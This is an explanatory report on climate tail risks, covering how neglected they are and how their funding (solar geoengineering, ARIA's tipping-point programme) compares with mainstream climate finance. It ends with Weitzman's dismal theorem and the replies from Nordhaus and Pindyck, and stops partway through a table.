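# Spending on climate tail risks versus mainstream climate finance

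## What climate tail risk is and how a problem is judged neglected

Climate tail risk is the danger from unlikely climate outcomes that would do very great harm. Examples include warming far beyond the central projections, the shutdown of a major ocean current, and a run of harvest failures and wars that kills a large part of humanity. The name comes from the thin far end of a probability curve, which statisticians call the tail. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, prefers the phrase "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes". The IPCC's glossary, *Annex I* (2023), also applies that phrase to outcomes whose probability is poorly known, which make up much of the tail.

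Most action on climate change addresses more than tail risks. Mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions or removing the gases from the air. Adaptation means adjusting to climate change to reduce the harm it does. Climate finance is public or private money spent on or invested in either. The IPCC says the term has no agreed definition, so two totals can differ simply because they count different things.

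Tail work is a much narrower category, covering research, monitoring or preparation aimed at the worst outcomes. It includes studies of extreme warming, instruments that watch for early signs of abrupt change, plans for societal catastrophe, and research on emergency cooling. Emergency cooling usually means solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation modification or SRM, which would reflect a little sunlight away from the Earth. The best-known proposal is to spray fine particles into the stratosphere. That would leave the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, and it carries a tail risk of its own. In *Climate Endgame*, a proposed research agenda on the worst climate outcomes, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) point to "termination shock", the abrupt warming that would follow if something interrupted the spraying. In their view, the median outcome of solar geoengineering may be better than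 the warming it offsets, but the worst case may be worse. There is also a political worry, called mitigation deterrence or moral hazard, that work on such a fallback could weaken the effort to cut emissions.

### Where the uncertainty about warming comes from

Nobody can forecast a century of energy policy, so climate modellers feed their models emissions scenarios, which are assumed paths of future emissions. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out the seven scenarios that will inform the next IPCC assessment. They require each one to be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is not negligible, and acknowledge that this is a subjective judgment. They assign no probabilities, so the scenarios don't show how likely very high emissions are. The highest scenarios in common use were previously RCP8.5 and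 its successor SSP5-8.5. The team now considers emissions on that scale implausible, and the new top scenario, called High, has about half the carbon dioxide emissions of SSP5-8.5 over the rest of the century. All seven scenarios also leave out any effect of climate damage on the economy or on emissions, an omission that matters most for the hottest of them.

Even if emissions were known exactly, the warming would still be uncertain because climate sensitivity, the long-run warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, is uncertain. The IPCC's best estimate is 3 °C. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) compares the new scenarios using 841 versions of a simple climate model, tuned to match the IPCC's assessment. In 90 percent of those versions, the sensitivity lies between 2.0 and 5.1 °C. The lower end of that range is 1 degree below the middle value and the upper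 end is 2.1 degrees above it, so within the range, sensitivity could exceed the middle value by about twice as much as it could fall short.

Sensitivity takes the amount of carbon dioxide in the air as given, but that amount is also uncertain because it depends partly on how the Earth system responds to warming. A feedback is a change caused by warming that then adds to the warming or dampens it. Thawing permafrost releases methane and carbon dioxide, and drought and fire in the Amazon release carbon stored in trees. Forests and oceans absorb part of what people emit, but they may come to absorb less. Earlier rounds of modelling left out some of this uncertainty because every group used the same prescribed concentrations of carbon dioxide. In the new round, models that can simulate the carbon cycle start from emissions and calculate the concentration. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect that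 this may widen the range of results.

Because climate sensitivity and the carbon cycle are uncertain, different emissions paths can lead to similar warming. Under the High scenario, Hausfather finds 3.3 °C of warming by 2100, with a 5 to 95 percent range of 2.6 to 4.4 °C. Under the Low scenario, which aims to keep warming below 2 °C, the figure is 1.8 °C, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 °C. The two ranges overlap slightly, although High involves more than five times as much carbon dioxide between 2024 and 2100. Cutting emissions makes high warming much less likely but does not guarantee a particular temperature.

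Some feedbacks may also set in abruptly. A tipping point is a threshold past which a part of the Earth system changes in a self-sustaining and often irreversible way. The IPCC calls a change irreversible if natural recovery takes much longer than the period of interest. Kemp and colleagues note that models often leave out tipping points and carbon-cycle feedbacks that could raise greenhouse gas concentrations. They also worry about a tipping cascade, in which one system passes its threshold and makes the next more likely to do so. A model that omits a threshold cannot show the warming that crossing it would cause, which is one reason to suspect that the published ranges stop too low. It is hard to estimate how much too low. Kemp and colleagues cite simulations in which the loss of low cloud decks at high carbon dioxide levels adds about 8 °C, but they class such effects as largely speculative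 and allow that unknown dampening feedbacks may exist too.

### Extreme warming and extreme harm

Kemp and colleagues separately define extreme climate change and global catastrophic risk, which are easy to confuse. Extreme climate change is a rise of 3 °C or more above preindustrial levels by 2100. Global catastrophic risk is the probability of losing a quarter of the world's population, along with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades. They concede that the one-quarter threshold is partly arbitrary. Warming could in principle exceed 3 °C without losses coming close to that threshold, or losses could reach it at a lower temperature.

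Moderate warming could cause very great harm by two routes, one of which is physical. The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, or AMOC, is the system of ocean currents that carries heat north through the Atlantic. Lenton, Milkoreit and colleagues (2025), in *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, judge it to be at risk of collapse below 2 °C of global warming. A collapse would bring severe winters to northwest Europe and harm food and water supplies worldwide, so the global average temperature would be a poor guide to the damage. They also judge the Amazon rainforest to be at risk of widespread dieback below 2 °C when deforestation is added to warming, and they report that warm-water coral reefs are already crossing their threshold at about 1.4 °C.

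The other route to catastrophe is what Kemp and colleagues call "societal fragility", the potential for smaller damages to spiral because societies are vulnerable, because one crisis sets off another, or because governments respond badly. Even without record heat, a failed harvest can lead to export bans, which cause a price spike and then unrest in a state that was already weak.

Evidence about one kind of tail risk is therefore only a limited guide to the other. If the highest emissions paths become implausible, extreme warming becomes less likely, but the risk to the AMOC or to fragile states does not necessarily shrink in proportion. The two kinds of risk also call for different work. Research on clouds and climate sensitivity mostly concerns how hot the world could get, while ocean monitoring and stress tests of the food trade concern how much harm more moderate warming could do.

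### How a 2 percent chance can outweigh the rest

Expected damage is the sum of each possible outcome's damage multiplied by its probability. The numbers below are invented, and the units do not matter.

| Outcome | Chance | Damage if it happens | Contribution to expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80% | 1 | 0.8 |
| Serious | 18% | 5 | 0.9 |
| Catastrophic | 2% | 100 | 2.0 |
| All outcomes | 100% | | 3.7 |

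The catastrophic outcome has a 2 percent chance of happening but accounts for 2.0 of the 3.7 units of expected damage, or 54 percent. Anyone who planned only for the most likely outcome would prepare for a damage of 1 and leave out most of the expected damage. Lowering the chance of catastrophe from 2 to 1 percent, and raising the chance of the mild outcome by the same amount, would remove about 1 unit of expected damage, which is more than the 0.8 units removed by eliminating all the damage in the mild outcome.

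This result depends heavily on the catastrophe's damage and probability, the two numbers in the table that are hardest to measure for the real climate. If the catastrophe does 50 units of damage instead of 100, its share falls to 37 percent, and halving its probability has about the same effect. The example also doesn't cover whether anyone knows how to lower the 2 percent probability, or what that would cost.

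In the real climate, as in the invented table, damage rises faster than temperature. Ackva, Sandkühler and Buxton-Walsh of Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, compare a set of economic models in *Guide to the changing landscape of climate philanthropy*, their summary of climate giving up to 2021. In the median model, damage grows about fivefold between 1.5 and 3 °C and about eightfold between 3 and 6 °C, or about 40-fold in all. That is less steep than in the table, but the three believe the models understate the harm. How much the tail adds to expected damage also depends on how quickly the probabilities shrink as the outcomes get worse, which is why economists argue about whether the tail is "fat".

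### Why neglectedness stands in for marginal returns

A large risk is not automatically a good place for the next dollar. What a funder wants to know is the marginal return, the good that one extra dollar would do, and for most problems nobody can estimate that directly. Neglectedness, meaning how few resources a problem receives, is a substitute that one can at least try to count. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving first created the framework in which it figures, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours helped to develop a quantitative version. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the marginal return into three factors, roughly as follows:

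good done per extra dollar = (good done per percent of the problem solved) × (percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources) × (percent increase in resources per extra dollar)

The factors are called scale, solvability and neglectedness. Multiplying them cancels the intermediate units and leaves good done per dollar. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar increases the budget, which is much larger for a tiny budget than for a huge one.

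Neglectedness matters because spending has diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so later money buys less. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives the rule of thumb that if two problems are similar in scale, the one with ten times the resources will be roughly ten times harder to make progress on. This follows if returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources buys the same amount of progress. An extra million dollars would then achieve as much for a problem that receives one million as an extra ten million would for a problem that receives ten million. 80,000 Hours finds logarithmic returns the most plausible assumption, but grants that returns may increase for a while when fewer than about a hundred people work on an issue, as could be the case for some kinds of work on tail risks.

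A little-explored problem is also attractive for its value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before making a decision. The first serious study may show that the problem is easier than everyone thought or that it is hopeless, and either finding helps direct later funding.

But people may have good reasons for not working on a problem. 80,000 Hours uses ageing as its example. Few institutes try to prevent its causes, partly because many scientists believe the task is very hard. There is also a good deal of indirect effort, since ordinary biomedical research produces results that bear on ageing. A count of budgets labelled "ageing" would miss this work, and 80,000 Hours corrects for it by giving such problems a lower solvability score.

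### A neglected part of a well-funded cause

Most disagreement about money for climate tail risk comes down to whether part of a cause can be neglected when the cause as a whole is not. 80,000 Hours has looked at climate change on both levels. Its *New report* (2016) treated the tail risks as a possible priority in their own right and suggested working on them through research on extreme risks and on geoengineering. Its profile of the whole problem, *Climate change*, rates the cause as far less neglected than the others 80,000 Hours prioritises.

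The two judgments can both be right if the part has diminishing returns of its own. Spending on solar panels, for example, leaves the easy discoveries about Atlantic currents still to be made. Ackva and colleagues describe a similar pattern within climate philanthropy. As giving surged up to 2021, it went heavily to clean electricity, and within that almost entirely to renewables, while funders paid little attention to heavy industry, heavy-duty transport or advanced nuclear power. About 35 percent of the money targeted the United States and about 10 percent Europe, which together account for at most 15 percent of future emissions. Ackva and colleagues do not call this regional skew a mistake, because rich countries also do most of the innovating, and their policies can easily have ten times as much effect abroad as at home. A mismatch between a part's share of the money and its share of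 the problem is a reason to look closer, but it does not prove that the part is neglected.

80,000 Hours warns that well-chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that a motivated person can make a problem look more or less pressing by redrawing its boundary. At the extreme, someone could define a cause as helping one poor person whom no charity has reached. That cause would have no funding and look infinitely neglected, even though helping this person does no more good per dollar than helping their neighbour.

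Scale and neglectedness need to be measured for the same problem. This is difficult for climate tail risk because mitigation also makes extreme warming less likely. Comparing the whole harm of the worst outcomes with only the small budgets for tail research overstates the neglect, because it leaves out mitigation. Counting all mitigation as spending on the tail understates it, since a wind farm, for example, does nothing to measure an ocean current or plan for a food crisis. How much mitigation to count as indirect effort is a judgment on which people can disagree even when they agree on every budget figure.

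### Shares, amounts and crowding out

Mainstream funding may also change how much work is done on tail risks. Crowding out means that one kind of funding reduces another, for instance because both draw on the same donors or scientists. Crowding in means that one kind increases another, perhaps by paying for satellites, models and trained people that tail researchers can then use.

Funding for tail work can grow even as its share of climate spending falls, so a falling share does not by itself show crowding out. If tail work receives 10 units of a climate budget of 1,000, and some years later 20 units of a budget of 4,000, its share has fallen from 1 percent to 0.5 percent but its funding has doubled. Under the logarithmic assumption, the marginal return depends on the amount of funding, so an extra dollar now buys about half as much progress as it did before, and tail work has become less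 neglected despite its smaller share.

The doubling also doesn't prove that mainstream money helped, because crowding out and crowding in depend on what would have happened otherwise. If tail work would have reached 30 units had the main budget stayed at 1,000, then the main budget's growth crowded out 10 units, even though the tail budget rose every year. If tail work would have stayed at 10, the growth crowded in 10. The budget figures are the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes evidence about how funders and researchers make decisions.

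## How much is spent on climate action and how much on its worst outcomes

In 2024 the world put about $2.01 trillion into climate mitigation and adaptation. Two of the better-documented areas of work on tail risks, solar geoengineering and a British programme to forecast tipping points, together receive roughly $75 million a year. The first figure is about 27,000 times the second, but they cover different kinds of money. Most of the $2.01 trillion comes from lenders, companies and households that expect a return, while those who fund work such as monitoring an ocean current rarely do.

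### Where two trillion dollars goes

Climate Policy Initiative, a research and advisory organisation, has tracked climate finance since 2011. Its report *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) puts the 2024 total at $2,008 billion. Of this, $1,907 billion went to mitigation, $64 billion to adaptation, and the remaining $36 billion to projects that do both, such as restoring mangroves, which store carbon and protect coasts from floods.

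Nearly all climate finance pays for equipment and construction. Energy systems received $954 billion, transport $497 billion, and buildings and infrastructure $364 billion, together about 90 percent of the total. Battery electric vehicles made up nearly 80 percent of transport spending.

Abraham and colleagues give a preliminary estimate of $2.06 trillion for 2025. Only five of their 22 datasets had complete 2025 data, and those five accounted for 22 percent of the total in earlier years. They filled in most of the rest from other organisations' figures and growth rates, so the 2024 figure is safer to use.

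For a comparison with tail work, the form in which people provide the money matters more than the sector it goes to.

| Form of finance in 2024 | Billion dollars | Share | What the provider expects back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 1,055 | 53% | Repayment, usually with interest |
| Equity, excluding households | 481 | 24% | A share of the profits |
| Household purchases | 332 | 17% | Lower bills, and the use of the car or appliance |
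| Grants | 134 | 7% | No repayment |
| Unknown | 6 | under 1% | |

Climate Policy Initiative counts household purchases as equity, which brings its equity total to $813 billion. Even without them, about three-quarters of the money is lending or investment. Only $51 billion of the debt is concessional, meaning cheaper than the market offers, and borrowers have to repay that too. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which keeps its own investment figures, similarly finds in *The financial choices shaping our energy futures* that commercial sources financed 85 percent of energy projects in advanced economies in 2025 and 67 percent in emerging and developing ones. Those shares cover fossil fuel projects as well as clean ones.

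Banks lend to solar farms because the farms will sell electricity for decades. Readings from an instrument moored in the North Atlantic bring in no comparable income, and a study of how a food crisis might spread earns nothing. Such work depends on governments and donors who do not expect their money back. Solar geoengineering has recently attracted commercial money, but it is an exception in the field.

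Climate Policy Initiative counts as a grant any transfer of cash, goods or services that the recipient doesn't have to repay, including a government's contribution to the cost of a project, so the $134 billion of grants is not a research budget. The accounts leave out research and development on new technologies because developers include those costs in the price of later projects, and counting both would count the same money twice. The list of sectors has no heading for climate science or solar geoengineering, and the nearest one is probably "disaster-risk management". Most tail work therefore seems to lie outside the two trillion dollars. A percentage calculated from the two sums compares separate pots of money and does not give tail work's share of a single budget.

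### How Climate Policy Initiative counts

Climate Policy Initiative explains how it calculates the total in *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2025* (2025), a guide to its tracking method. It counts commitments, the sums that lenders or governments have firmly agreed to provide, in the year of the agreement. The money may be paid out over several years, and some of it may never be paid if a project is cut back or cancelled. Payments would be a better measure of effort, but too few institutions report them. The total also counts a subsidised loan at its full value, although the subsidy, which is the interest the lender gives up, is much smaller.

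Climate Policy Initiative doesn't count trading in existing assets, which builds nothing new, or guarantees and insurance, which may never pay out. It also leaves out feed-in tariffs, which pay wind and solar owners a set price for their power, because they mostly repay an investment it has already counted. It excludes nuclear power, which it considers too contested, and nearly all spending on electricity grids, because it is hard to tell which power lines serve renewables. Where data are missing, it prefers to undercount.

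The IEA draws its boundaries differently from Climate Policy Initiative. Abraham and colleagues compare the two counts for 2024. Without fossil fuels, the IEA's total is $2,031 billion, against $2,008 billion in their own Climate Policy Initiative count. The totals are close largely by coincidence. The IEA includes $388 billion for grids, where Climate Policy Initiative has $1 billion, and $72 billion for nuclear and other clean power, where Climate Policy Initiative has none. Climate Policy Initiative counts $492 billion for transport, against the IEA's $312 billion. It includes the full price of an electric car, while the IEA includes only the extra cost of an efficient vehicle. Climate Policy Initiative also counts adaptation, forestry and waste, which the IEA leaves out.

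Both totals are about two trillion dollars, but the extra money the world spends because of climate change is less than that. For example, a household that buys an electric car would often have bought some car anyway.

Revisions can be large, as when better data and methods raised the 2019 figure from $900 billion in the 2025 edition to $1,000 billion in the 2026 edition. Including Abraham and colleagues' provisional estimates for grids ($121 billion), metro systems ($102 billion) and protective spending by households ($17 billion to $25 billion) would raise the 2024 total to about $2.25 trillion.

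The adaptation figure is probably the least reliable of the main figures. A company that raises its factory floor above flood level rarely reports the cost as adaptation, and Climate Policy Initiative says it has limited data on such private spending. The Government of India makes a related complaint in *India submission 7th BA*, a filing with the United Nations climate convention. It says the headline figure of two trillion dollars does not show that about 95 percent of the money goes to mitigation.

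Uncertainty about total climate finance has little effect on the comparison with spending on tail risks. Raising the total from $2.0 trillion to $2.25 trillion lowers the ratio of tail-risk spending to the total from 0.0022 percent to 0.0020 percent. Errors in the estimate of tail-risk spending matter far more, because a single missing programme can change that estimate by half.

### Solar geoengineering

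*Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?*, a detailed count by SRM360, an organisation that publishes information on the subject, finds $267 million of funding worldwide from 2007 through 2025. About $214 million of this came from 2021 to 2025. Adjusted for inflation, that is $221 million, or about $44 million a year. Funders have publicly committed a further $154 million from 2026 onwards.

Stardust Solutions, a for-profit US-Israeli firm, has raised $75 million, all of it since 2023, which is 28 percent of all the funding SRM360 has found. Without Stardust, the 2021 to 2025 average would be about $28 million a year instead of $44 million. The company may take years to spend what it has raised, so the $44 million overstates actual spending on solar geoengineering in those years.

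SRM360 estimates that research received 51 percent of solar geoengineering funding through 2025, or about $136 million over 19 years. Non-profit organisations that work on public awareness and advocacy received 21 percent, about $56 million. The research figure is therefore a better starting point than the total for estimating what the world has spent on studying whether solar geoengineering works and what it might damage.

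The method is in SRM360's *SRM Funding Tracker*. The team searches grant databases, tax filings and announcements, then asks the organisations themselves to confirm or correct the figures. It marks each transaction as vetted, estimated or unknown. An unknown transaction is one that certainly took place but whose size nobody has disclosed, and it adds nothing to the total. Where one organisation passes a grant on to another, SRM360 counts the money once. It calls the result conservative, and there are several reasons to agree:

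- It leaves out organisations that give only a small part of their effort to solar geoengineering.
- It covers only methods that could affect the climate of the whole planet, so it omits thickening sea ice and brightening local surfaces.
- Some funders have not shared their full records. China has publicly reported only $1.8 million, and information from there is scarce.

SRM360 counts only part of the £56.8 million ($77.2 million) budget of a British programme on "climate cooling", because the programme also pays for work on sea ice and has not yet allocated all its money.

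Some of the other choices affect who appears to have the money, but not the total. When SRM360 knows the size of a grant but not how the recipients divided it, it splits the sum evenly among them. It credits a joint research grant entirely to the lead organisation. Its figures for individual countries and institutions are therefore less reliable than its worldwide figure.

SRM360's *What's New in Solar Geoengineering Funding?* (2026) discloses that senior staff of two organisations in the field, the Degrees Initiative and Reflective, sit on SRM360's board. This doesn't show that its figures are wrong, but it makes an outside check useful. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Research reveals increase in solar geoengineering funding in last five years* (2026) describes a separate report, *Who Funds and Who Pays*, which found that funding rose from a little under $6 million in 2020 to over $60 million by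 September 2025. If those are yearly amounts, SRM360's average of $44 million falls between them. *The Research & Funding Landscape of Solar Radiation Modification (SRM)*, from the German Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt), calls the data limited and the overall scale of investment unclear. The true figure could plausibly be twice SRM360's, but it would be surprising if it were ten times as high.

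### Forecasting tipping points

The largest single item after solar geoengineering is *Forecasting Tipping Points*, a programme run by the Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. The programme aims to build an early warning system for tipping points and focuses mostly on the ocean south of Greenland. ARIA put in £81 million when the programme began in 2025, and the budget is now £114 million. ARIA attributes the increase to what the early projects showed about the scientific need and to demand from prospective users. It wants a basic working system by 2030.

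The £114 million is about $155 million at the exchange rate SRM360 uses for ARIA's other programme. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice of the first call for proposals, describes a five-year programme. If that length still holds, this UK programme spends an average of about $31 million a year, more than the whole world put into solar geoengineering between 2021 and 2025, excluding Stardust.

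Part of ARIA's £114 million budget has no recipient yet, as the call for the second round closed on 2 December 2026. In the first round, ARIA expected to invest at least £10 million in designing new sensors, £16 million in deploying sensors around Greenland and £20 million in computer models. ARIA now lists 25 funded teams. One recipient, the National Oceanography Centre, has over £11 million for eight projects, according to Ocean News' *NOC Awarded Funding to Enhance Climate Tipping Point Early Warning Systems*. ARIA's money pays for a first version of the early warning system, which would be of little use if it stopped after five years, so ARIA is looking for co-funders who could help keep it running.

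### Tail work that neither figure includes

The two items add up to the $75 million a year. The sum is rough because it combines an average for 2021 to 2025 with a budget that runs from 2025 to about 2030. It is also a lower bound because it leaves out several kinds of work on tail risks.

The clearest example of spending outside the $75 million is the ocean arrays, lines of instruments that measure the AMOC directly. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 61 experts, who broadly agreed that the direct record, about 20 years long, is still too short to separate human-caused weakening from natural variation. ARIA's programme only began in 2025, so other funders paid for nearly all of that record. The $75 million also excludes the European Union's research projects on tipping points and research on societal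 catastrophe of the kind that Kemp and colleagues proposed.

Estimating spending on the worst climate outcomes takes more than looking up budgets. An ocean array also serves ordinary oceanography, and its data help test widely used climate models. Whoever makes the estimate must decide whether to count all of the array's cost as tail-risk spending, half of it, or only the part that would disappear if nobody feared a collapse of ocean circulation. Research on societal catastrophe is even harder to count, because relevant studies may be funded from budgets for food security, conflict or disaster planning, under titles that don't mention climate extremes.

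Even if the missing work cost ten times as much as solar geoengineering and ARIA's programme combined, the three together would total about $825 million a year, only 0.04 percent of climate finance. The gaps matter more in a comparison with a research budget of a few billion dollars, where $825 million would no longer be a small amount.

### Which denominator for which question

In the most quoted comparison, SRM360 divides its $44 million figure for solar geoengineering by clean energy investment of more than $2 trillion in 2025 and gets 0.002 percent. Using other sources for the larger number barely changes the result. IEA's *Global energy investment set to rise to $3.3 trillion in 2025* (2025) forecasts $2.2 trillion for that year, including nuclear power and grids, and IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026) forecasts the same amount for 2026. Climate Policy Initiative's total for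 2024 also gives 0.002 percent.

This ratio shows how small the field is compared with total world investment in dealing with climate change. It can also put a proposed increase in perspective. An amount equal to 0.01 percent of climate finance would be $200 million a year, more than four times what solar geoengineering received. But the ratio is weak evidence of anyone's priorities, because no person or institution allocates the two trillion dollars. A family choosing an electric car is not deciding against research on cloud physics, and a bank that turned down a wind farm would look for another loan to make rather than fund that research.

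Dividing by only the $134 billion of grants, which excludes loans and investments, raises the ratio to 0.03 percent. This comparison is fairer because both sides are now mostly money that nobody repays, but the grants still pay mainly for projects and services.

Philanthropy comes closer to a real choice, because a foundation can decide how to divide its climate budget. ClimateWorks, a non-profit that advises climate donors, estimates in *Funding trends 2026* (2026) that foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion to mitigation in 2024, about 2.1 percent of all giving worldwide. It is much surer of the amount from foundations, which Mountford puts at $6 billion in Packard Foundation's *In conversation Nancy Lindborg and Helen Mountford*. More than half of the range's midpoint therefore comes from estimates of individual giving.

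SRM360's $44 million is 0.3 percent of $15 billion, the middle of the range. But the $44 million includes government grants and Stardust's venture capital, while the $15 billion is philanthropy alone. SRM360's totals put limits on the philanthropic part. Philanthropy supplied $102 million of the funding through 2025. All funders together had provided only about $53 million before 2021, so at least $49 million of the philanthropic money must have arrived from 2021 through 2025. Philanthropic funding therefore averaged between $10 million and $20 million a year over those five years. That is 0.07 to 0.14 percent of climate philanthropy, at most about half of the 0.3 percent figure.

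Martin, Elliott and van Osdol (2026), in *The State of the ARC, Fall 2026*, estimate that extreme climate risks receive less than 0.1 percent of climate philanthropy and about 0.001 percent of climate finance. They give no method, and they have an interest in the answer because they work at Advanced Research for Climate Emergencies, which starts and promotes research programmes on such risks. Their philanthropic figure implies less than $15 million a year, which is possible but leaves little room for anything besides solar geoengineering. Their figure for climate finance implies about $20 million a year, less than half of what SRM360 finds for solar geoengineering alone. They may be using a narrower definition or rounding loosely, but 0.001 percent is too low for tail work as defined here.

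For research on the tail, the most informative denominator would be public spending on climate research, because science agencies choose between climate topics and their grants pay for the same kinds of people and instruments. The numerator should again cover the same kind of spending. SRM360's totals imply that governments provided between $7 million and $17 million a year for solar geoengineering from 2021 to 2025, and ARIA's tipping-point programme brings the public sum to roughly $40 million to $50 million. The tail's share would be a little under 1 percent if governments spent $5 billion a year on climate research, and about 0.2 percent if they spent $20 billion. Both denominators are only illustrations, and a real estimate would have to define climate research, which might include a weather satellite or a study of crop genetics.

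Like tail risks, a central and much-discussed part of the climate problem can receive a very small share of research money. *The misallocation of climate research funding* (2020) draws on 4.3 million grants from 333 donors, worth $1.3 trillion in all. Between 1990 and 2018, the natural and technical sciences received almost nine times as much for climate research as the social sciences did, and only 0.12 percent of all research funding went to the social science of mitigation. The 0.12 percent is a share of funding for research in every field, including medicine and physics, so it can't be compared with a share of climate research funding.

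The annual amounts, $44 million or $75 million, are more useful than any of the ratios for judging what an extra dollar might add.

| Tail work | Amount a year | Compared with | Ratio | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering, all funders | $44 million | Climate finance, $2,008 billion, or clean energy investment, $2.2 trillion | 0.002% | How large is the field beside the whole climate effort? |
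| Solar geoengineering and ARIA's tipping-point programme | $75 million | Climate finance, $2,008 billion | 0.004% | The same, for two pieces of tail work |
| Solar geoengineering, all funders | $44 million | Climate grants, $134 billion | 0.03% | How large is it beside money that nobody repays? |
| Solar geoengineering, all funders | $44 million | Climate philanthropy, about $15 billion | 0.3% | How large is the field beside all climate giving? |
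| Solar geoengineering, philanthropy only | $10–20 million | Climate philanthropy, about $15 billion | 0.07–0.14% | How do donors divide their gifts? |
| Solar geoengineering, governments only, and ARIA's tipping-point programme | $40–50 million | Public climate research, $5–20 billion (illustrative) | about 0.2–1% | How do science funders divide their budgets? |
| AMOC arrays, EU tipping-point projects, research on societal catastrophe | Outside all the amounts above | | | How far do the ratios understate tail work? |

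## The view that the tail is neglected inside a rich cause

Solar geoengineering and ARIA's tipping-point programme together get about $75 million a year. That is tiny compared with the two trillion dollars of mainstream climate finance, though a small sum can still be enough. People who think it is far too little argue that the worst outcomes account for much of what is at stake in climate change, while nearly all the money and most of the research go to the likely outcomes. The economist Martin Weitzman made the most ambitious case that the worst outcomes matter this much.

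### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Cost-benefit analysis of climate policy compares the expected damage with the cost of prevention. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that this method can break down when nobody is sure of the probabilities themselves. He called the result the dismal theorem. In its simplest version it rests on four assumptions:

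1. The value of one extra unit of consumption, which economists call marginal utility, is C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, halving people's consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much to them.
2. The logarithm of future consumption, after climate damage, follows a bell curve. People know the centre of the curve but not its spread.
3. They can learn about the spread only from a limited number of observations, and nothing they knew beforehand rules out a very wide one.
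4. Consumption has no floor, so marginal utility can rise to infinity as consumption approaches zero.

Since nobody knows the spread, the best forecast is an average over many bell curves, some narrow and some very wide. The wide ones add probability far from the centre, which gives the average a fat tail even though each bell curve has a thin one. As outcomes get worse, probability falls exponentially or faster in a thin tail but more slowly in a fat one, here roughly as a power of the distance from the centre. More observations raise that power, but no finite number makes the tail thin.

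Marginal utility, meanwhile, grows exponentially with the same distance. If probability falls as the tenth power of the distance, each doubling of the distance divides the probability by about 1,000. With η = 2, lowering the logarithm of consumption from −5 to −10 multiplies marginal utility by about 22,000, and the next doubling, to −20, multiplies it by about 485 million. Whatever the power, marginal utility eventually rises faster than probability falls, so the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is infinite. Taken literally, this result means that society should give up almost everything it has to make the future slightly safer.

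The infinity in this example comes from outcomes in which hardly anyone would be alive, because the product of probability and marginal utility starts to grow only after consumption has fallen below 1 percent of today's level. Weitzman knew this and set a minimum level of consumption, which he derived from the price society would pay to avoid its own end. Economists similarly infer the value of a life from what people pay to reduce small risks of death. His theorem is that as the price society would pay rises without limit, so does the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption, however many observations there are.

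In his numerical example, the price is 1,000 times consumption per person and the chance of a life-ending catastrophe is about 0.5 percent. Society should then be willing to pay about 83 percent of its consumption to remove the risk. At 100 times consumption, roughly the usual figure for one person's life, the same formula gives 33 percent, and nobody knows the right multiple for a civilisation.

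Weitzman also had to argue that the climate's own tail is heavy. He averaged 22 published studies and put the chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 7 °C at about 5 percent. He then added the carbon that warming itself would release and assumed a 5 percent chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually cause more than 10 °C of warming, and a 1 percent chance of more than 20 °C. He called these figures wildly uncertain. They now look high, since only about 5 percent of the model versions in Hausfather's comparison have a sensitivity above 5.1 °C.

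### Replies from Nordhaus and Pindyck

William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known cost-benefit models of climate change, found the dismal theorem mathematically interesting but doubted that it applied to the climate. In a 2010 discussion draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, he distinguishes two ways a tail can matter. Officials deciding how far from a fault line to allow building might plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000, then in 10,000. If the safe distance grows but eventually levels off, the tail matters and the officials can still make a decision. If it never levels off, there is no best distance, and this is the only case the dismal theorem describes. Nordhaus calls it strong tail dominance.

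He thinks the assumption about marginal utility is unrealistic. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the probability that it will hit has a million zeros after the decimal point. People don't behave like that, and few would say they should.

Nordhaus also shows that a fat tail is not sufficient to make expected marginal utility infinite. In his simplified version, where the probability of very low consumption falls as a power k, this happens only if η, which measures aversion to risk, is at least k + 1. To estimate k, he looked at falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. With a k of 3, η would have to be at least 4, which he considers higher than people's normal aversion to risk.

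This evidence is weaker than it looks. For falls in output of more than 70 percent, his own estimate of k is about 2.4, so an η of 3.4, which is within the range economists use, would be enough. His sample also consists of single countries, most of which could trade with the rest of the world or receive aid from it, and includes no case where the whole world economy failed at once.

Nordhaus's most damaging point for anyone setting a budget is that the theorem gives the value of a safer future but not what any policy would achieve. He notes that if nothing could stop the very worst asteroids, the harm they would do should have no effect on what we spend.

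In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) accepts that there are good reasons to expect a fat tail but puts a limit on marginal utility. He compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution of warming, each with about a 10 percent chance of 4.5 °C or more. The chance of 10 °C or more is 0.7 percent under the thin-tailed distribution and 4.1 percent under the fat-tailed one. He assumes that 10 °C of warming would destroy 91 percent of consumption. The table uses his formulas with η = 2 to show the expected value of an extra unit of consumption, as a multiple of its value without warming, when marginal utility stops rising at different temperatures.

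| Marginal utility stops rising at | Consumption lost by then | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
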